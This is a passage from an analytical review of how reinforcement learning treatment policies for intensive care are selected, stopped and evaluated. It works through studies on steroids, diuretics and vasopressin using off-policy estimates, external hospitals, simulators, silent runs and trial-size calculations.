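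A rule based on the lower bound would therefore have stopped training about 50 epochs earlier than one based on the error. The main article doesn't connect the end of training to either signal or compare policies saved at different epochs. The researchers computed the lower bound repeatedly during training, so its 95 per cent confidence level does not apply to the first epoch at which the policy passed.

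Rising agreement with the doctors was weak evidence of a good policy, because a policy that never gave steroids would have agreed with them on 55 per cent of days, only 8 points less than the trained policy. On the test admissions, the trained policy agreed with the doctors on 59 per cent of days, compared with 52 per cent for never giving steroids.

The policy's preference for withholding steroids may be an artefact. Doctors have tended to reserve them for sicker patients, and Bologheanu and colleagues expected this to bias the policy towards giving none. The preference was visible by epoch 50, well before the other two signals would have ended training, so stopping at either of those points would not have prevented it. The database also contained no clinical notes, so the researchers could not identify patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support.

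The test results do not settle the question. Mortality was 22.4 per cent for days on which the doctors did what the policy recommended and 28.3 per cent for other days. When the policy recommended no steroids, the figures were 25.9 and 32.2 per cent, and when it recommended steroids, they were 33.0 and 34.3 per cent. These figures cannot all come from the same days, because an overall rate cannot be lower than the rates in both of its parts. Even with consistent figures, the comparison could be confounded.

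Some patients may also have contributed to both training and testing, because the sizes of the three groups match a split of the 3,051 admissions rather than the 2,946 patients. This problem is small, since at most 105 admissions were repeats.

### Diuretics: a test on the next year's patients

Lee and colleagues describe their selection procedure in much more detail. Their pipeline, PROP-RL, chose once a day for the first eight days in hospital whether to give a diuretic. The reward was +100 if the patient left hospital alive and −100 if they died there.

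1. Divide the 29,765 stays from 2015 to 2018 at random into training and validation groups, in ten different ways.
2. For each division, train a neural network to summarise the patients' measurements, and group the summaries into between 20 and 160 states.
3. Estimate the doctors' policy in each state, and train a treatment policy for every combination of settings.
4. Score the policies on the validation stays with WIS. Reject those whose effective sample size is under 10 per cent of the validation group.
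5. Choose the settings that do best across the ten divisions, and train a final policy with them on all 29,765 stays.
6. Test that policy on the 6,805 stays from 2019.

Estimated mortality on the 2019 stays was 5.70 per cent under the policy and 6.22 per cent under the doctors. The 95 per cent interval for the reduction, −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, just includes zero. The effective sample size was 3,168, nearly half of the test group, which is large for a study of this kind.

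This is partly because the policy seldom departs from what the doctors did. It left the decision to them in 36 of its 60 states. In the other 24, it would have changed 3,858 daily decisions, about 7 per cent of those in the test data. Half of the changes came from two states in which the policy always gave a diuretic and doctors gave one about a third of the time. Among the 2,152 stays that included either state, estimated mortality fell from 3.8 to 2.2 per cent, with an interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points.

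Leaving decisions to the doctors also made it possible to evaluate the policy. Without that step, no combination of settings reached the minimum effective sample size, so Lee and colleagues could not select a policy. They interpret this as overfitting. It also follows from the weights, since a policy that gives the same treatment in every state soon disagrees with the doctors.

Testing on a later year can reveal changes in practice or the mix of patients that a random split would hide. Mortality rose from 5.2 per cent in the earlier stays to 6.2 per cent in 2019, and the estimated benefit remained. But the test can't rule out a bias present in both periods. Patients in the two states were older than average and had mildly impaired kidneys, which may be why doctors hesitated to give diuretics. If doctors withheld them mainly from patients with the weakest kidneys, the data from both periods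 would overstate the drug's benefit.

One of the study's checks is weak evidence that its 60 states captured how doctors behave. Lee and colleagues estimated mortality under the doctors' own policy at 6.2 per cent, and took the match with the observed rate as a sign that the states did so. But they list an effective sample size of 6,805 for that estimate, which is possible only if every stay has the same weight. With equal weights, the estimate equals the observed mortality however poor the states are.

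The ten divisions also split the data by hospital stay. The 36,570 stays came from only 23,945 patients, so stays from the same patient could fall on different sides of a division. With 60 states and a yes-or-no decision, the final policy has little capacity to memorise individual patients, but the network that defines the states has more. The researchers did not write a formal protocol or register the study in advance, so outsiders can't verify that the 2019 results did not influence the design.

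### The evidence ladder

Zhao places tests of this kind in a longer sequence. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, arranges the evidence for a treatment policy in six steps:

1. *Formulation*: the states, treatments and rewards make clinical sense.
2. *Identification*: the records contain enough information to compare the treatments.
3. *Estimation*: off-policy evaluation favours the new policy.
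4. *Stress testing*: the result survives plausible changes in patients, rewards and assumptions.
5. *Prospective evaluation*: the policy helps when clinicians use it.
6. *Lifecycle monitoring*: it continues to help after its introduction.

A stopping rule belongs to the third step, so it can't make up for a failure at the first or second. To move a policy from records to patients, Zhao recommends starting with replayed records and simulation, then testing in other hospitals, running the policy silently, letting it give limited advice, and finally running a controlled trial. This order puts the least risky tests first. The recommendation comes from a narrative review, and nobody has measured whether policies tested in this order do better.

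### Simulators with known outcomes

In a simulator, researchers can run every checkpoint and see when the policy starts to get worse. They can also measure the error of an off-policy estimate directly. Frost and colleagues did this in their diabetes simulator and found that FQE estimates were up to three times too optimistic.

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) provides a simulator built from patient records. For sepsis, it tracks six measurements and lets a policy adjust three treatments at irregular times. Policies train on one group of simulated patients and then treat another, so the benchmark can reveal overfitting to the first group. It reports an organ-function score separately from lactate, which it uses as a measure of safety.

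The simulated patients are limited by the records used to build them. Wang, Kawano and colleagues fit a separate model to each patient's own history, combining simplified equations of physiology with a neural network. If a patient never received a high dose of vasopressor, the simulated response to a high dose depends on the equations and on extrapolation. A simulator fitted to confounded records can also reproduce the confounding, and a policy that has learned the same bias will then perform well in the simulator.

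### Patients from other hospitals

A policy can learn habits specific to one hospital. In the steroid study, one of the more influential measurements was the protein level in cerebrospinal fluid, which doctors rarely test. Bologheanu and colleagues suggest that the policy was responding to doctors' decision to order the test, which points to a neurological illness. In a hospital that orders the test for other reasons, the same pattern could mislead the policy.

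Liu, Xu and colleagues trained their ventilator policy on one US database (eICU) and tested it on another (MIMIC-IV). Estimated mortality fell from 14.3 to 12.1 per cent in cross-validation on the first database and from 30.6 to 29.1 per cent on the second. The relative reduction was about 15 per cent on the first and 5 per cent on the second. Some of the original gain may have been overfitting, but the patients in the second database were also sicker, and it isn't possible to tell from this study which explains the difference.

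The baseline mortality figures also raise doubt about the policy's estimated benefit. Of all eICU patients in the study, 18.2 per cent died, yet the evaluation estimates mortality under the physicians' policy at 14.3 per cent. That gap of 3.9 percentage points is larger than the estimated benefit of 2.2 points.

External testing also misses errors that researchers introduce into both data sets. When a missing measurement had no earlier value, Liu, Xu and colleagues filled the gap with the next recorded value, which doctors could not have known yet. They did this in both databases, so a policy that benefited from the leaked information would have benefited in both.

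#### Vasopressin at 227 other hospitals

OVISS has the broadest external test of the eight studies. Kalimouttou and colleagues trained their policy on patients from five Californian hospitals, then tested it on patients from 227 other hospitals. The policy recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of the external patients, while doctors gave it to 31 per cent. It recommended starting the drug at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for the doctors.

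The WIS estimate favoured the policy by 31 points of reward (interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 test patients from the original hospitals, the difference was 15, but the interval (−48 to 129) is too wide to be informative. In a separate analysis of the external patients, the odds of death were 19 per cent lower when doctors did what the policy recommended (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

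These results make it unlikely that the policy just memorised Californian patients. They don't show that its reward or time steps were well chosen, because the external tests used the same ones. The results were no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, and its confidence interval included 1.

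The reward is open to question. It subtracted 20 points for death and gave one point for each hour of survival, plus extra points for improving measurements. The Bottom Line points out that, counting only survival time and death, the reward is the same for a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours as for one who dies there after 44. It also objects that the algorithm was not penalized for recommending treatments that no patient in a similar state had received.

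Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, use OVISS to show clinicians how to appraise such studies. They argue that even a discount factor of 0.90 gives heavy weight to the long term, and suggest trying 0.5 to 0.7. But with one-hour steps, 0.90 reduces a reward a day later to 8 per cent of its value, so the original analyses already covered fairly short horizons. The paper's criticism of the comparison rules is stronger. One of these rules was easy to beat because it added vasopressin only when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, although guidelines mention 0.25 to 0.5 as a common point for adding it.

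Confounding remains the main alternative explanation. The data did not include when patients received effective antibiotics or when doctors controlled the source of infection. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value of 1.46, so an unmeasured factor that raised the chance of following the policy and the risk of death by 46 per cent each could explain the result. By the same formula, increases of about 27 per cent would be enough for the confidence interval to include no effect.

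They also ran a negative control, testing whether following the policy was linked to death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. No such link should exist, and the odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.44. The interval includes 1, so the control passed, but it also includes a false association as strong as the reported benefit (1/0.81 is about 1.23).

Randomised trials provide an outside check on the OVISS estimate. According to Murray and colleagues, trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a 5 per cent relative reduction in mortality, with an interval from a 13 per cent reduction to a 4 per cent increase. With mortality around 40 per cent, the odds ratio from OVISS corresponds to a relative reduction of about 12 per cent. That is just inside the interval, but the trials mostly tested whether to give the drug, while OVISS examined when to give it.

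### Silent running beside clinicians

In a silent run, the policy receives live patient data and records its recommendations, but clinicians don't see them. This can reveal problems that don't show up in completed records, such as laboratory results that arrive too late or measurements stored under different names.

It also directly tests whether information is leaking from the future. Researchers can save each live recommendation, then run the same policy a week later on the completed record for the same moment. If the two recommendations differ, the policy is using information that was not available at the bedside. The ventilator policy would be a good candidate for this test because of how its developers filled gaps in the data.

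The number of disagreements is also informative. The diuretic policy disagreed with doctors on about 7 of every 100 daily decisions in the 2019 data. If it disagreed on 20 of every 100 in a silent run, either clinical practice or the data feed would have changed, and the retrospective score would no longer apply.

A silent run can't show whether the policy's advice is better, because patients still receive the treatment their doctors choose. Outcomes from the run are new retrospective data, with the same confounding as the earlier data. But they can help check a policy that researchers selected from many checkpoints, since none of these patients influenced the selection.

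### Prospective trials

A randomised trial can detect a harmful policy whatever the cause of the harm, because it randomly assigns which patients receive the advice. Its results also include effects that no retrospective test can measure, such as clinicians ignoring recommendations or growing tired of alerts. Zhao found that prospective evaluations of reinforcement learning in healthcare were too few, and their outcomes too varied, to combine into an overall estimate.

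Researchers can test low-risk decisions, such as when to send a patient a reminder, in a *micro-randomised trial*, which randomises each decision instead of each patient, so one person can provide hundreds of comparisons. Zhao warns that such rapid experiments would be unethical for high-risk treatments.

Trials can also test the general direction of a learned policy without using the policy. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, with death within 28 days as the main outcome. Each hospital alternates between adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and adding it at 0.4. These thresholds lie on either side of the median doses in OVISS, so the trial should show whether starting earlier helps on average,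 but not whether the OVISS policy picks the right moment for each patient.

The size of a trial depends heavily on which patients it includes. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients. The table applies this formula to the diuretic and vasopressin estimates, assuming that clinicians always follow the advice.

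| Comparison | Mortality without and with the change | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Diuretic policy, all patients | 6.22% and 5.70% | 32,500 |
| Diuretic policy, stays that include the two disputed states | 3.80% and 2.22% | 1,800 |
| Vasopressin, effect from OVISS | 40% and 35.1% | 1,500 |
| Vasopressin, effect from earlier trials | 40% and 38% | 9,300 |

A trial of the diuretic policy would be far more practical if it enrolled only patients whose treatment the policy and the doctors are likely to disagree on. The vasopressin figures show the danger of planning a trial around a retrospective estimate, since a trial with 1,500 patients per group would probably miss an effect of the size that earlier trials suggest. Trials that randomise whole hospitals need even more patients.

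No hospital could run trials of this size for every checkpoint. Researchers have to choose one policy beforehand, and if it fails, the trial alone won't show whether they trained it for too long or on biased records.

### Reporting how training ended

Lee et al. and Kalimouttou et al. both followed TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models. Neither group states in its main article how many iterations produced the final policy. Lee et al. point to a separate guideline, DECIDE-AI, for early trials in clinics.

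Zhao proposes an *evidence card* for reinforcement learning. Researchers would describe policy training separately from the choice of settings, and evaluate every policy on patients whose data they had not used for tuning. They would report at least two kinds of off-policy evaluation where possible, the effective sample size, and the share of decisions with too little support in the data. They would also list the policies they rejected during development and name the highest step of the ladder they reached.

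Like Rhee's checklist, the card has no entry for training length or the stopping rule. A few more lines could give the number of checkpoints scored, the rule for choosing among them, and the date when anyone first looked at the test results. Readers could then estimate how much selection had inflated the validation score and judge whether the test patients were untouched.
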